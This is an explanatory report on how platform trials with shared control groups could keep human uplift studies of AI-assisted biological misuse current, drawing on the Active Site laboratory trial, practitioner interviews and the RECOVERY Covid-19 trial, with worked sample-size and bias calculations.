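# Platform trials as a way to keep human uplift evidence current for new AI models

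## What does a human uplift study measure, and why does its result go out of date?

A human uplift study measures how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model changes people's performance on a task. Researchers give the model to some participants, withhold it from others and compare the two groups. The change caused by the model, called uplift, can be negative if the model misleads its users. Researchers have run such studies on programmers, lawyers, customer-service staff and students. In AI safety, the studies mostly concern misuse, and test whether a model would let an untrained person do serious harm that they could not do alone, such as making a biological weapon. Developers and governments use the results when deciding what safeguards a model needs.

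A careful human uplift study takes months, and developers replace their models faster than that. Medicine has a related problem, because it has more candidate treatments than it can test in separate trials, each set up from scratch. One response is the platform trial, which stays open while researchers add and drop treatments, normally with a shared control group. Whether that design could keep uplift evidence current depends on what an ordinary uplift study measures and which part of its result goes out of date.

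### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of AI help in a physical biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on five laboratory tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together, the tasks model the steps a trained biologist takes to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used only harmless materials. It told participants what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

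An independent statistician used a computer program to assign each participant at random to one of two arms (groups working under different conditions). The 77 people in the AI arm had the internet and the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The 76 people in the control arm had only the internet, and the team blocked every AI tool it knew of. Some participants were more dexterous or knew more biology than others, but random assignment spread them across both arms, so a large gap in results is hard to attribute to anything except the models. The team assigned everyone in a single batch, so both arms worked during the same weeks, in the same laboratory, with the same internet.

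A trial's outcome is what the researchers count. Hong and colleagues' outcome, fixed before the trial began, was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which arm each sample came from. But participants knew their own arm, which is unavoidable when the treatment is a chatbot, so the trial also measured the effect of their expectations of AI.

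Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed the central tasks, as did five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%). The effect is usually expressed as a difference, here 1.4 percentage points lower in the AI arm, or as the ratio of the AI arm's success rate to the control arm's, here 0.79. With nine successes in total, one more or one fewer in either arm would have changed both figures considerably, so neither means much without its confidence interval, a range that conveys how far chance could have shifted the estimate. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. Hong and colleagues give an interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio, so the data are compatible with models that cut a novice's chance of success to a quarter and with models that more than double it.

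A trial can find an effect that does not exist, which is a type I error, or miss one that does. Hong and colleagues accepted a 5% risk of a type I error on their main test, which tested only for improvement. Their result was far from significant, since models that gave no help would produce one at least as favourable about 76% of the time. A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. The team planned for 90% power, assuming from pilot simulations that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would finish. Subject experts and experienced forecasters polled in a companion survey expected 12% and 27%. All these figures were too high. At the control arm's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean about 12% of the AI arm finishing.

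The trial was informative, but it does not show that the models gave no help. The difference is more informative here than the ratio. Newcombe's method, a standard one, applied to the same counts gives an interval for the difference of about −10 to +7 percentage points. That makes the 22-point gain the team had planned for very unlikely under the conditions of this trial. The interval is also consistent with a doubling from 6 or 7% to 13%, which may matter a great deal to someone worried about rare but catastrophic misuse.

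Some of the other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI arm had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The gap was widest on keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, just short of the trial's threshold for significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, that gap passed the threshold, at 79.7% against 62.5%. This second comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because people chose whether to keep attending, so it no longer rests wholly on random assignment. The team also did not correct for testing several outcomes, which raises the chance of a false positive. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI arm had got further at 21 of them.

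The team fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a "typical" task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (This is a Bayesian credible interval, the range to which the statistical model assigns 95% probability. Its upper end matches that of the raw ratio by coincidence.) The 1.4 figure is often quoted as the trial's main result, but the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval includes both no effect and a lower chance of success with AI. The result is most reliable as an upper limit, because it makes an average gain of more than about 2.6 times per task improbable.

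Even the ceiling applies to a particular situation. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks as separate exercises, not as parts of one project. They were novices, so neither the result nor its interval covers trained biologists. Participants in the AI arm could switch freely among the three companies' products, and the list grew during the trial, with GPT-5 available from 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18 August, four days before the last session. The trial therefore estimates the effect of having whatever those companies offered that summer, not the effect of a single model.

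### How fast the models change

The trial's last session was on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the capabilities of AI systems, keeps a table of release dates. A selection from it, set beside the trial's dates, shows what the three companies released in the meantime.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | First session; the strongest models on offer include o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic |
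| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5; the AI arm gets it the same day |
| 18 August 2025 | The AI arm gets Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released on 5 August |
| 22 August 2025 | Last session |
| 29 September 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |
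| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6; OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex |
| 18 February 2026 | Hong and colleagues publish the trial |

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro the day after publication.

The Hindustan Times, in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026), counted four new frontier models with better biological capabilities in the six months Active Site took to publish its trial. Joe Torres, the trial's senior author, told the newspaper that these models seemed less likely than the ones his team had tested to invent plausible but wrong genetic sequences. Such errors, along with wrong supplies, were among the main things that held the AI arm back on its hardest task. Torres's comment is one researcher's impression, and no measurement of uplift supports it. Active Site has planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026, but the newspaper expected the models to have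 improved again by the time its results came out.

In July, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), reported how often the leading AI model changes. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for AI models) into one index and records which model ranks highest at each date. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days. The eight weeks of laboratory work at Active Site were therefore longer than a typical lead, and the 34 weeks from the first session to publication were nearly five times as long as one.

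The seven-week figure somewhat exaggerates the rate of real change, because Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score as a new leader, even when the gap is within the margin of error. Epoch AI notes that several models would have led for longer if only clear gains counted. But the change over the life of the trial was larger than the margin of error. On Epoch AI's index, o3, which was among the strongest models participants had at the start, scores about 147. GPT-5.3-Codex, released 13 days before publication, scores about 156, and the two margins of error do not overlap. The index does not show how much a given rise in points would change a novice's success at a laboratory bench.

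Releases have come faster since Epoch AI's count ended. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, reports that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 44 models between January and 18 November 2026, 12 of them in the final six weeks. That tally mixes small, cheap models with flagships, but three flagships, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out within nine days that November, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

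Active Site was quick for its field. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank that follows trials in economics, looked at the planned dates of 741 registered research projects involving AI. According to CGD's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), the projects were planned to last 11.3 months on average, which covers more than three generations of models at the recent rate of flagship releases. Analysis and writing take additional time. CGD also points out that by the time a team publishes, the company may have withdrawn the model that the team tested, so nobody can repeat the study.

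### What practitioners report

The best source on how model changes affect uplift studies, as seen by the people who run them, is a set of interviews by a team led from RAND, a US research institute. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues approached 53 people with experience of running such studies and interviewed the 16 who agreed to take part, for 30 to 70 minutes each, in July and August 2025. Two team members independently coded each transcript, and the group sorted the findings into nine methodological problems and nine proposed remedies. RAND published the first version in March 2026 as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, a working paper that may not have gone through formal peer review, and the team revised it in May.

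The interviews covered 16 distinct studies, 15 of them randomised trials. Six dealt with biology or biological risk, and seven looked at whether AI could help a worst-case attacker. Three of the 16 will probably never be made public because of security or commercial secrecy. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

An uplift study of the median size, 110 participants, can detect a large effect but will usually miss a moderate one. Suppose it has two equal arms and 20% of the control arm succeed. By the usual formula, it has about an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a model that raises the success rate to 45%, but only about a 20% chance if the model raises it to 30%. Such a study could hardly measure the difference between one model and its successor, which is likely to be smaller than the difference between a model and no model. A stricter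 significance threshold would reduce power further at the same sample size. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for a type I error risk of only 0.5% in studies that make novel causal claims, a tenth of what Hong and colleagues allowed.

The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed worried less about new model releases than about unannounced changes to the model under test. A developer can adjust a model's safety filters, instructions or tools without changing its name. One interviewee, planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had begun to refuse requests it had earlier carried out, and by then the team could no longer get the previous version. Paskov and colleagues treat this as the one problem on their list that older experimental fields have rarely faced, since a drug does not change its composition halfway through a trial.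 They note that if some participants get the altered model while others in the same arm still have the old one, the comparison suffers. If everyone gets it at once, the comparison remains valid, but the estimate now describes exposure to a changing product over some weeks, as at Active Site, and no longer a particular model. Interviewees proposed using a model snapshot, a fixed version of the model and its settings that the developer commits not to change until the study ends.

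Users also change. One interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used an AI tool, but quite possibly a good deal for the same person after six months of practice. Another pointed out that repeating a study with the same people half a year later would not be the same study, because they would all be more familiar with the tools. Active Site tried to even out differences in familiarity by giving all participants four hours of training before random assignment. It is unclear how much AI skill mattered in that trial, since people in the AI arm who used the models more did no better on the cell-growing task. But the trial could only test novices with the AI skill they had in the summer of 2025.

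The third complaint was cost. A benchmark can be rerun on a new model with little effort, but rerunning an uplift study means recruiting new people. One interviewee described reviewers who asked for results on further models as if this were a small request. In the Active Site trial, participants attended 37 sessions each on average, which comes to more than 22,000 hours of paid time, not counting staff, supplies or the laboratory.

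These interviews have weaknesses as evidence. Thirteen of the 16 interviewees were men, nearly all worked in the United States, and only one worked for an AI company, though companies run many of the studies that inform release decisions. The interviewees were also describing their own difficulties, and Paskov and colleagues did not check how large these problems were in practice. Shen Zhou Hong, first author of the Active Site trial, also co-wrote the interview study, so the two are not independent. The account of how studies go out of date is still credible because the trial's dates support it.

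### What an old result still answers

An uplift estimate applies to the models, people, tasks and dates that were studied. The Active Site trial estimated, with a wide interval, how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices in a laboratory. That estimate will be as good in ten years as it was in February 2026, but it is not direct evidence of how much today's models would help novices today. Every release widens the gap between the models the trial tested and the ones people use. One of Paskov's interviewees also pointed out that studies usually test how well people use a model now, whereas those who must decide on a release want to know how well people will use it after several more years of practice.

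Adjusting an old uplift estimate to match a newer model's benchmark scores would require knowing how much uplift increases with each gain in scores. The Active Site trial is the strongest reason to doubt that this would work. Models of its generation already outscored experts on written biology tests, yet they produced no clear increase in completed work. Hong and colleagues offer explanations, for instance that novices could not tell wrong answers from right ones, but the trial included only one generation of models, so they cannot estimate how uplift changes as scores rise. A 2026 reanalysis of the trial's chat transcripts is an attempt to learn more from the existing data.

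A finding of little or no uplift goes out of date faster than a finding of large uplift. If the trial had found a large uplift, the result would still be largely informative, because later and more accurate models would probably help novices at least as much, unless the companies' safeguards prevented it. A finding of little or no uplift is evidence about models that people have since stopped using, and newer models may help novices more. Hong and colleagues make a similar point when they warn that their figures may not be suitable for estimating the worst case at the frontier.

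The control arm's result also goes out of date, though this is easier to overlook. Uplift is measured against what people can do without the model, and what they can do with the internet changes as search engines and other everyday tools add AI. Four of the 76 people in the Active Site control arm admitted to occasionally using AI tools despite the ban. A team studying today's models therefore cannot simply give a new model to a new group and compare its success rate with the control arm's 6.6% from 2025. If it follows the Active Site design, it has to recruit both arms again, about 150 people, half of whom will never use the new model.

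## What is a platform trial, and what does a shared control group save?

In a platform trial, researchers normally compare every treatment with the same control group. A team testing a new AI model this way would add one arm to a trial already under way, instead of starting a separate trial with its own control group. How many people this saves depends mainly on how many arms are open at the same time.

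### How a platform differs from other trials

Wilcox, Littleford and colleagues (2025) compare platform trials with ordinary trials in *Adaptive Platform Trials*, a manual for the Australian Clinical Trials Alliance. In an ordinary trial, two or three arms open together, recruit to a fixed size and close, and stopping early is unusual. In a platform trial, arms start and stop independently, and the organisers expect to stop some of them. The trial as a whole has no fixed size or end date.

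A platform trial runs under a master protocol, a single document that fixes recruitment, tasks, outcomes and analysis for every present and future arm. Each new treatment adds an appendix with its specific details. Separate trials often recruit different people and measure different things, so a difference between their results may have nothing to do with the treatments. Arms that are open at the same time under one master protocol recruit similar people and score them in the same way.

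Basket, umbrella and platform trials all use a master protocol. *Recommendations for planning and conducting clinical trials with master protocol designs* (Batuca, del Álamo and colleagues, 2025) defines a basket trial as one that tests a single treatment in several diseases. An umbrella trial tests several treatments in one disease, usually by sorting patients into subtypes and matching a treatment to each. A platform trial also tests several treatments in one disease, but it has no planned end, and treatments enter and leave according to a decision rule. In uplift research, a basket trial would test one model on several kinds of task, such as virology and hacking. A platform trial would test a changing set of models on the same task, which is closer to what is needed to keep the evidence current.

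Most platforms are also adaptive, meaning the organisers change them in planned ways as results come in, but Batuca and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require this. A platform's scope can also be loose in practice. Wilcox and colleagues give a change of disease as an example of something outside it, yet RECOVERY, the largest Covid-19 platform, now studies influenza and other pneumonia.

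### The life of an arm

To add an arm, the organisers write an appendix that names the treatment and states who may receive it. Ethics committees and regulators then review the addition to a trial they already know. For an AI model, the appendix would specify the model snapshot, its tools and settings, and whether the developer had switched off its safety filters. The team would not have to redesign the laboratory tasks or the scoring, because the master protocol would already contain them.

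The arm opens when the organisers add it to the options to which a computer assigns participants. Staff check which open arms each new participant could join, and the computer then chooses at random among those arms and the control group. Someone who cannot join one arm, perhaps because the treatment is out of stock at that site, can still enter the trial for the others.

While the arm is recruiting, an independent committee may review its results at planned points, and these interim analyses can end the arm early. Some platforms, such as I-SPY 2 in breast cancer and REMAP-CAP in intensive care, have more elaborate rules for ending arms early than RECOVERY does. If the arm doesn't end early, it closes at its planned size. The team then follows its last participants to the end, analyses that one comparison and publishes it. The trial keeps recruiting controls for as long as any other arm is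 open.

Publishing the results of a finished arm partly unblinds the comparisons that are still running. The report includes the control group's results, and some of those control participants also belong to the ongoing comparisons. Staff who read it learn some of the control results for those comparisons while they are still recruiting and assessing participants.

### RECOVERY

RECOVERY (Randomised Evaluation of Covid-19 Therapy) is a trial run from the University of Oxford. Its first protocol is dated 13 March 2020, and the first patient entered six days later. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021), who reported the final results for the steroid dexamethasone, wrote that 176 hospital organisations in the United Kingdom took part and recruited about a tenth of all Covid-19 patients admitted in the country.

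The procedures were simple because the hospitals were overloaded. A doctor entered a few details about a consenting patient on a web page, which displayed the assigned treatment. Staff filled in one follow-up form when the patient left hospital, died or reached 28 days, whichever came first. The main outcome was death within 28 days, which the team could check against national records. Patients and doctors knew who was receiving which treatment, but that knowledge is less likely to distort a count of deaths than a judgement about symptoms.

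Patients in the control group received their hospital's usual care, and the others received usual care plus one of the treatments on trial. Each patient was twice as likely to get usual care alone as to get any particular treatment. The first treatments included lopinavir–ritonavir (an HIV medicine), low-dose steroids and hydroxychloroquine (a malaria medicine). According to *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap*, an early version of the trial also included interferon beta, which the organisers soon replaced with the antibiotic azithromycin.

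Hospitals recruited 11,303 patients between 19 March and 8 June 2020. For 1,948 of them dexamethasone was not an option, either because the hospital had none or because the doctor thought the patient definitely needed it or definitely should not have it. The computer assigned 4,321 of the other 9,355 to usual care alone, 2,104 to dexamethasone and 2,930 to one of the other three drugs.

Those 4,321 are only some of the patients who received usual care. Under version 26 of the RECOVERY trial's protocol (2023), a control patient counts in a comparison only if the computer could have assigned that patient to the treatment being tested at that moment. A patient whose hospital had run out of dexamethasone could not serve as a control for dexamethasone, but could for hydroxychloroquine. A patient for whom all four drugs were possible counted in all four comparisons. Under this rule, treated patients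 and controls were eligible for the same drug in the same weeks of the epidemic, and only the computer's random choice determined who received it. Medical statisticians call controls selected this way concurrent controls.

The hospitals used 4,321 control patients for the 5,034 patients they treated from this pool. If each of the four drugs had had its own usual-care group, with the same ratio of two control patients to each treated patient, they would have needed about 10,000.

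The trial began without a planned sample size because nobody knew how many patients there would be or how many would die. The steering committee set one later, without seeing results by treatment. It calculated that 2,000 patients on dexamethasone and 4,000 on usual care would give at least 90% power to detect a fall in mortality from 20% to 16%, at a 1% risk of a type I error. The committee stopped recruitment to the dexamethasone arm on 8 June, after more than 2,000 patients had joined it.

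Within 28 days, 482 of the 2,104 patients assigned to dexamethasone had died (22.9%), against 1,110 of the 4,321 controls (25.7%). After adjusting for age, Horby and colleagues estimated that dexamethasone lowered the death rate by 17%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 25%. The benefit depended on how ill the patient was. Among people on ventilators, 29.3% died with dexamethasone and 41.4% without it. Among those receiving only oxygen, the figures were 23.3% and 26.2%. Patients who needed neither did no better with the drug and may have done worse (17.8% died, against 14.0% without it). The organisers announced the preliminary results on 16 June, less than 100 days after first drafting the protocol, and British hospitals adopted the treatment that day.

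The control group kept recruiting. The table lists the main changes to the trial, most of them taken from the protocol's version history. The closing date for the last Covid-19 arms comes from the RECOVERY trial's *Information for site staff in the UK*, and the latest entry comes from a safety report by the RECOVERY trial (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 21 March 2020 | Protocol adds hydroxychloroquine |
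| 7 April 2020 | Protocol adds azithromycin |
| 14 May 2020 | Protocol adds convalescent plasma (blood plasma from recovered patients) |
| 8 June 2020 | Dexamethasone arm closes |
| 18 June 2020 | Protocol drops hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone |
| 3 July 2020 | Protocol drops lopinavir–ritonavir |
| 10 September 2020 | Protocol adds laboratory-made antibodies |
| 19 November 2020 | Protocol adds colchicine, an anti-inflammatory, and drops azithromycin |
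| 12 November 2021 | Protocol adds three treatments for influenza |
| 31 March 2024 | Last two Covid-19 comparisons close |
| 2026 | Four comparisons still open, three in influenza and one in pneumonia |

According to its summary for European hospitals, the RECOVERY trial has included more than 48,000 patients and produced clear results on fifteen Covid-19 treatments, five of which saved lives.

During the RECOVERY trial, dexamethasone became part of usual care, so many of the patients in its tests of later Covid-19 drugs were already taking it. A long-running trial that compares treatments with usual care therefore measures what each treatment adds to current practice, which changes over time.

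The organisers also began to randomise patients more than once. They might first assign a patient to antibodies or no antibodies, and then separately to aspirin or no aspirin. In this factorial design, everyone in the trial can contribute to both comparisons, which reduces the number of patients needed even more than sharing controls does. It works when patients can take the treatments together and neither drug changes the other's effect much. The design suits AI models poorly, because a participant with two models would use whichever seemed better.

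The epidemic was a major reason for RECOVERY's speed in 2020. The influenza comparisons entered the protocol in November 2021. By 11 May 2026, the largest had 1,361 patients and the smallest 458, including controls, according to a letter from the monitoring committee on the website of the RECOVERY trial (2026). A platform reduces the number of people a team needs, but the team still has to recruit them.

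### How large should the control group be?

RECOVERY's two-to-one ratio has an arithmetic behind it, whether or not the organisers chose it for that reason. Suppose that k arms are open at once, each with m people, and that they share a control group of c people. Let s² be the variance of one person's result, a measure of how widely results scatter. The average of a group has a variance of s² divided by the group's size. An uplift estimate is one average minus another, and the variance of a difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances:

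variance of one uplift estimate = s²/m + s²/c

A larger control group reduces the second term for every comparison in the trial. But if the total number of participants, N, is fixed, each extra control participant means one fewer in another arm, which increases the first term for that arm's comparison.

To find the balance, write the control group as r times the size of one arm, so that c = rm. The total is then N = km + rm, and m = N/(k + r). Substituting this in gives:

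variance = (s²/N) × (k + 1 + r + k/r)

Only r + k/r depends on the size of the control group. The two terms multiply to k, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Here they are equal when r² = k, so the best control group is √k times the size of one arm. It is twice the size of an arm when there are four arms and three times the size when there are nine.

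At this best ratio, the bracket equals (1 + √k)². If the control group is the same size as each treatment arm, it equals 2(k + 1). If the team instead splits the same N participants across k separate two-arm trials, the equivalent figure is 4k. With four treatments, the three numbers are 9, 10 and 16. The number of participants needed for a given precision is proportional to these numbers, so four separate trials need 60% more people than one trial with equal groups.

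Moderate departures from the ideal ratio of control group to arm size also add few people. With four arms, equal groups require 11% more people than the ideal ratio, and a control group three times the size of an arm requires about 4% more. RECOVERY's patients could on average have received a little over two of the four drugs, which implies a best ratio of about one and a half. The trial used a ratio of two, which reduced precision very little.

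### What sharing would save in an uplift trial

The Active Site trial, in which 6.6% of the control arm finished the central laboratory tasks, could not rule out that the models of 2025 had doubled a novice's chance of success. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power and the usual 5% type I error rate takes about 320 people in each of two equal groups. Four separate trials of four models would then need 4 × 640 = 2,560 people. One trial with four model arms and a shared control group, all the same size, would need 1,600. If the control group were twice the size of each model arm, the trial would need 480 controls and 240 people per arm, or 1,440 in total. The same calculation for other numbers of models follows.

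| Models tested at once | Separate trials | One trial, equal groups | One trial, control group √k times an arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| 2 | 1,280 | 960 | about 930 |
| 4 | 2,560 | 1,600 | 1,440 |
| 10 | 6,400 | 3,520 | about 2,770 |

The last column is optimistic because the square-root rule assumes that results vary equally in every group. When the outcome is success or failure, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The variance is 0.062 at 6.6% and 0.115 at 13.2%, so it is nearly twice as high in the model arms as in the control group, and extra people are more useful there. With the actual rates, the four-model trial with a doubled control group needs between about 1,380 and 1,570 people. The lower figure comes from a test that calculates chance variation as if all groups had the same success rate. The higher one comes from a test that lets the rates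 differ, which is also how a team would normally calculate a confidence interval for the uplift. By that second method, equal groups need about 1,590 people, so doubling the control group saves only about 20. At low success rates, nearly all of the gain comes from sharing a control group rather than enlarging it.

When about half the participants achieve an outcome, as in the Active Site trial's cell-growing task, the variances are almost equal and the rule works as intended. Detecting a rise like the one observed there, from 55.3% to 68.8%, would take about 200 people per group, so the three designs would need 1,600, 1,000 and 900 people to test four models.

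These savings matter more in uplift research than they did in RECOVERY, where the patients were in hospital anyway. Active Site paid participants for an average of about 148 hours each. At that rate, replacing four separate trials with one equal-group trial would require 960 fewer people and about 142,000 fewer paid hours. The remaining 1,600 people would still make the trial ten times the size of Active Site's, with a correspondingly higher cost. Lowering the accepted risk of a type I error from 5% to 0.5% would raise every figure in the table by about 70%.

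The control group also doesn't help distinguish one model from another. If one model doubles the 6.6% success rate and its successor triples it, detecting the difference with 80% power takes nearly 500 people in each model's arm, however many controls there are. A team that mainly wants to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one should therefore put fewer people in the control group than the square-root rule suggests, and more in the model arms.

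### When the control group is unrepresentative

A drawback of a shared control group is that a chance error in it affects the results for every model. In the example above, a control group of 320 people with a true success rate of 6.6% should produce about 21 successes. By chance, about one such group in five will produce 17 or fewer, a rate of at most 5.3%. Every model in the trial then appears at least 1.3 points more helpful than it is. Four separate trials would have four control groups, whose chance errors would mostly differ.

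The uplift estimates are correlated because every comparison includes the same control group error, which contributes the s²/c term in the variance formula. The correlation between any two estimates is m/(m + c), which is one half with equal groups and one third when the control group is doubled. This is another reason to make the control group large.

Sharing a control group also affects false positives. Suppose that four models give no uplift and that the team tests each at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false positive is about 19% in four separate trials. In one trial with groups of equal size it is about 16%, because false positives tend to occur together when the models share a control group. But the chance of two or more false positives rises from 1.4% to about 3.4%. A reader who sees several models pass the test in one trial may take the results as confirming one another,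 when one unrepresentative control group could have produced them all.

In RECOVERY's dexamethasone comparison, the dexamethasone group was on average 1.1 years older than the usual-care group, an imbalance that chance would produce about once in a hundred trials. Older patients are more likely to die, so Horby and colleagues adjusted for age, though this was not in their original analysis plan. The raw death rate ratio was 0.89 and the age-adjusted estimate was 0.83, with most of the difference probably due to age. Horby and colleagues report that the results without the adjustment were similar. If the usual-care group had been the one with an unusual average age, the comparisons of other drugs with that group would have needed the same correction.

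Mistakes in a shared control group, like bad luck, affect the estimated uplift of every model. If some controls secretly used AI tools, for example, every estimate would probably fall. Neither problem would change the models' ranking, because the control group's error cancels when a team subtracts one model's uplift from another's.

### When arms open one after another

The savings in the table require all the arms to be open at the same time. RECOVERY came close in the spring of 2020, when doctors had several candidate drugs at once. AI models are released one by one, so the savings are smaller if a team follows RECOVERY's rule and compares each arm only with controls enrolled during the same period.

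Suppose again that there are four models and 320 people per arm, and that each arm recruits for four months. Each arm needs 320 controls recruited during the same four months, so the trial must recruit 80 controls a month for as long as any arm is open. If all the arms open together, recruitment lasts four months and the trial needs 320 controls and 1,600 people in total. If a new arm opens every month, recruitment lasts seven months and the trial needs 560 controls and 1,840 people. If a new arm opens every two months, it needs 800 controls and 2,080 people, which saves half as many people as opening all the arms together. If each arm waits for the one before to close, the trial needs 1,280 controls and 2,560 people, the same as four separate trials.

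So the saving depends on how many arms overlap, and the number of models the platform tests hardly matters. By Epoch AI's count, the leading AI model changes about every seven weeks. If a team opened an arm for each new leader and recruited to it for eight weeks, two arms would rarely be open at once. Each new model would need 320 participants in its own arm plus about 280 new controls, or about 600 people instead of 640.

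A team could increase the overlap by recruiting more slowly, but each result would come later, which defeats the purpose of keeping the evidence current. It could also wait and test several models in one batch. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out six days apart in November 2025, could have shared a control group from the start, with 960 people instead of 1,280. In a quieter season, though, the first model in a batch might wait months for the others. Third, the team could count control participants who joined before the new arm opened. That would restore most of the saving, but the older controls would have worked at a different time from the people using the new model, so random assignment would no longer guarantee a fair comparison.

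## What goes wrong when controls recruited earlier are compared with a newer model?

If people without the model now do better or worse than they did when the earlier controls took part, a team that includes those controls in its comparison will mistake part of that change for an effect of the model.

### Concurrent and non-concurrent controls

Suppose a trial opens with a control group and one model, A, and a second model, B, joins later.

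| | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 80 people | 40 people |
| Model A | 80 people | 40 people |
| Model B | not yet open | 40 people |

All 120 control participants are concurrent controls for model A, because the computer could have assigned any of them to model A. For model B, only the 40 who joined in period 2 are concurrent. The other 80 are non-concurrent controls for model B, because they joined before it entered the trial and had no chance of getting it.

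Controls should have been eligible to receive the new model, as well as enrolled at the same time. The FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), draft guidance from the US medicines regulator, recommends comparing a drug only with "concurrently eligible" controls. RECOVERY followed the same rule when a hospital had run out of a drug. In an uplift trial, a developer might allow its unfiltered model at only one of three laboratories. Controls at the other two would overlap with the model in time but could never have received it, and they may differ from the people at the first laboratory.

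### How large the error is

Let p be the control group's success rate in period 2, and let d be the change since period 1, so that early controls succeeded at a rate of p − d. Let w be the share of all controls who came early. If the team pools all the controls, their average success rate is:

w(p − d) + (1 − w)p = p − wd

Everyone who used model B worked in period 2. If the model truly adds u to the success rate, their rate is p + u, and subtracting the pooled control rate gives:

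estimated uplift = (p + u) − (p − wd) = u + wd

The error is wd, the change in control performance multiplied by the share of controls who came early.

Suppose that 6% of the 80 early controls succeed and 12% of the 40 later ones do, perhaps because search engines have improved. If model B has no effect, 12% of its users succeed too. The pooled control rate is 8%, so model B appears to add 4 percentage points. The formula gives the same answer, since d is 6 points and w is two-thirds.

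Recruiting more people would not help, because the error depends on proportions, not numbers. With ten times as many people in every group, the pooled comparison would still be wrong by 4 points, but its confidence interval would be much narrower. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level should wrongly find an improvement about 2.5% of the time, but here it would do so about 60% of the time.

If control performance falls over time, the error reverses and the comparison underestimates uplift. Suppose 12% of early controls succeed but only 6% of later ones, and model B raises the success rate by 4 points, to 10%. With twice as many early controls as later ones, the pooled control rate is also 10%, so the model appears to give no uplift. In misuse testing this is the more dangerous error, because a developer might release the model with too few safeguards.

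A milder form of the error can affect model A, even though all of its controls are concurrent. Suppose that model B took up places in period 2 that would have gone to model A, so that A received only 20 people then instead of 40. Four-fifths of A's participants would have come early, but only two-thirds of the controls. If A has no effect either, 7.2% of its users succeed against 8% of the controls, and the model appears to do slight harm. The general formula is:

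error = d × (share of controls who came early − share of the model's users who came early)

Model B's error is wd because none of its users were recruited early. This matters for platform trials because the best size for a shared control group, relative to one arm, changes with the number of open arms. When the allocation ratio changes, the FDA recommends that the analysis account for the time periods, for example by comparing treated people and controls within each period.

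### What can change during an uplift trial

*Time Trends in Clinical Trials* (Viele, 2023) distinguishes additive changes, which affect every arm equally, from interactive changes, which alter the treatment effect. The error for model B is the same in both cases, because it depends only on how far control performance has shifted. But the distinction determines whether analysts can correct the error, since the usual statistical corrections assume an equal trend in every arm. It also affects what the uplift estimates mean.

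In an uplift trial, the change most likely to affect the two groups differently is the spread of AI into the internet that controls search. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, because each change is too gradual to notice. It would mostly affect the control group, since a slightly better search engine may help people a lot when it is all they have but adds little for those who already have a strong chatbot.

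When only the controls improve, uplift really shrinks. Suppose model A's users succeed 12% of the time throughout, while the controls rise from 6% to 12%. The model adds 6 points in period 1 and nothing in period 2. With the numbers in the table, the trial would report an uplift of 4 points, even though all of model A's controls are concurrent. Viele notes that a trial here estimates the average effect over its whole duration, weighted by how many people joined at each time. The 4 points are a correct average, but they overstate what the model adds in period 2.

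Interviewees were also concerned that participants are becoming more skilled with AI. This mostly affects results in the model arms, because control participants without a chatbot have little use for the skill. It would therefore cause hardly any error when a team pools early and late controls, but it would distort comparisons between models tested at different times. If model A gains 5 points over its controls in spring and model B gains 8 over its own in autumn, some of the difference may come from the autumn users' greater skill. Interviewees suggested measuring AI skill at recruitment and balancing the arms on it. The measurements would at least show whether later recruits are more experienced.

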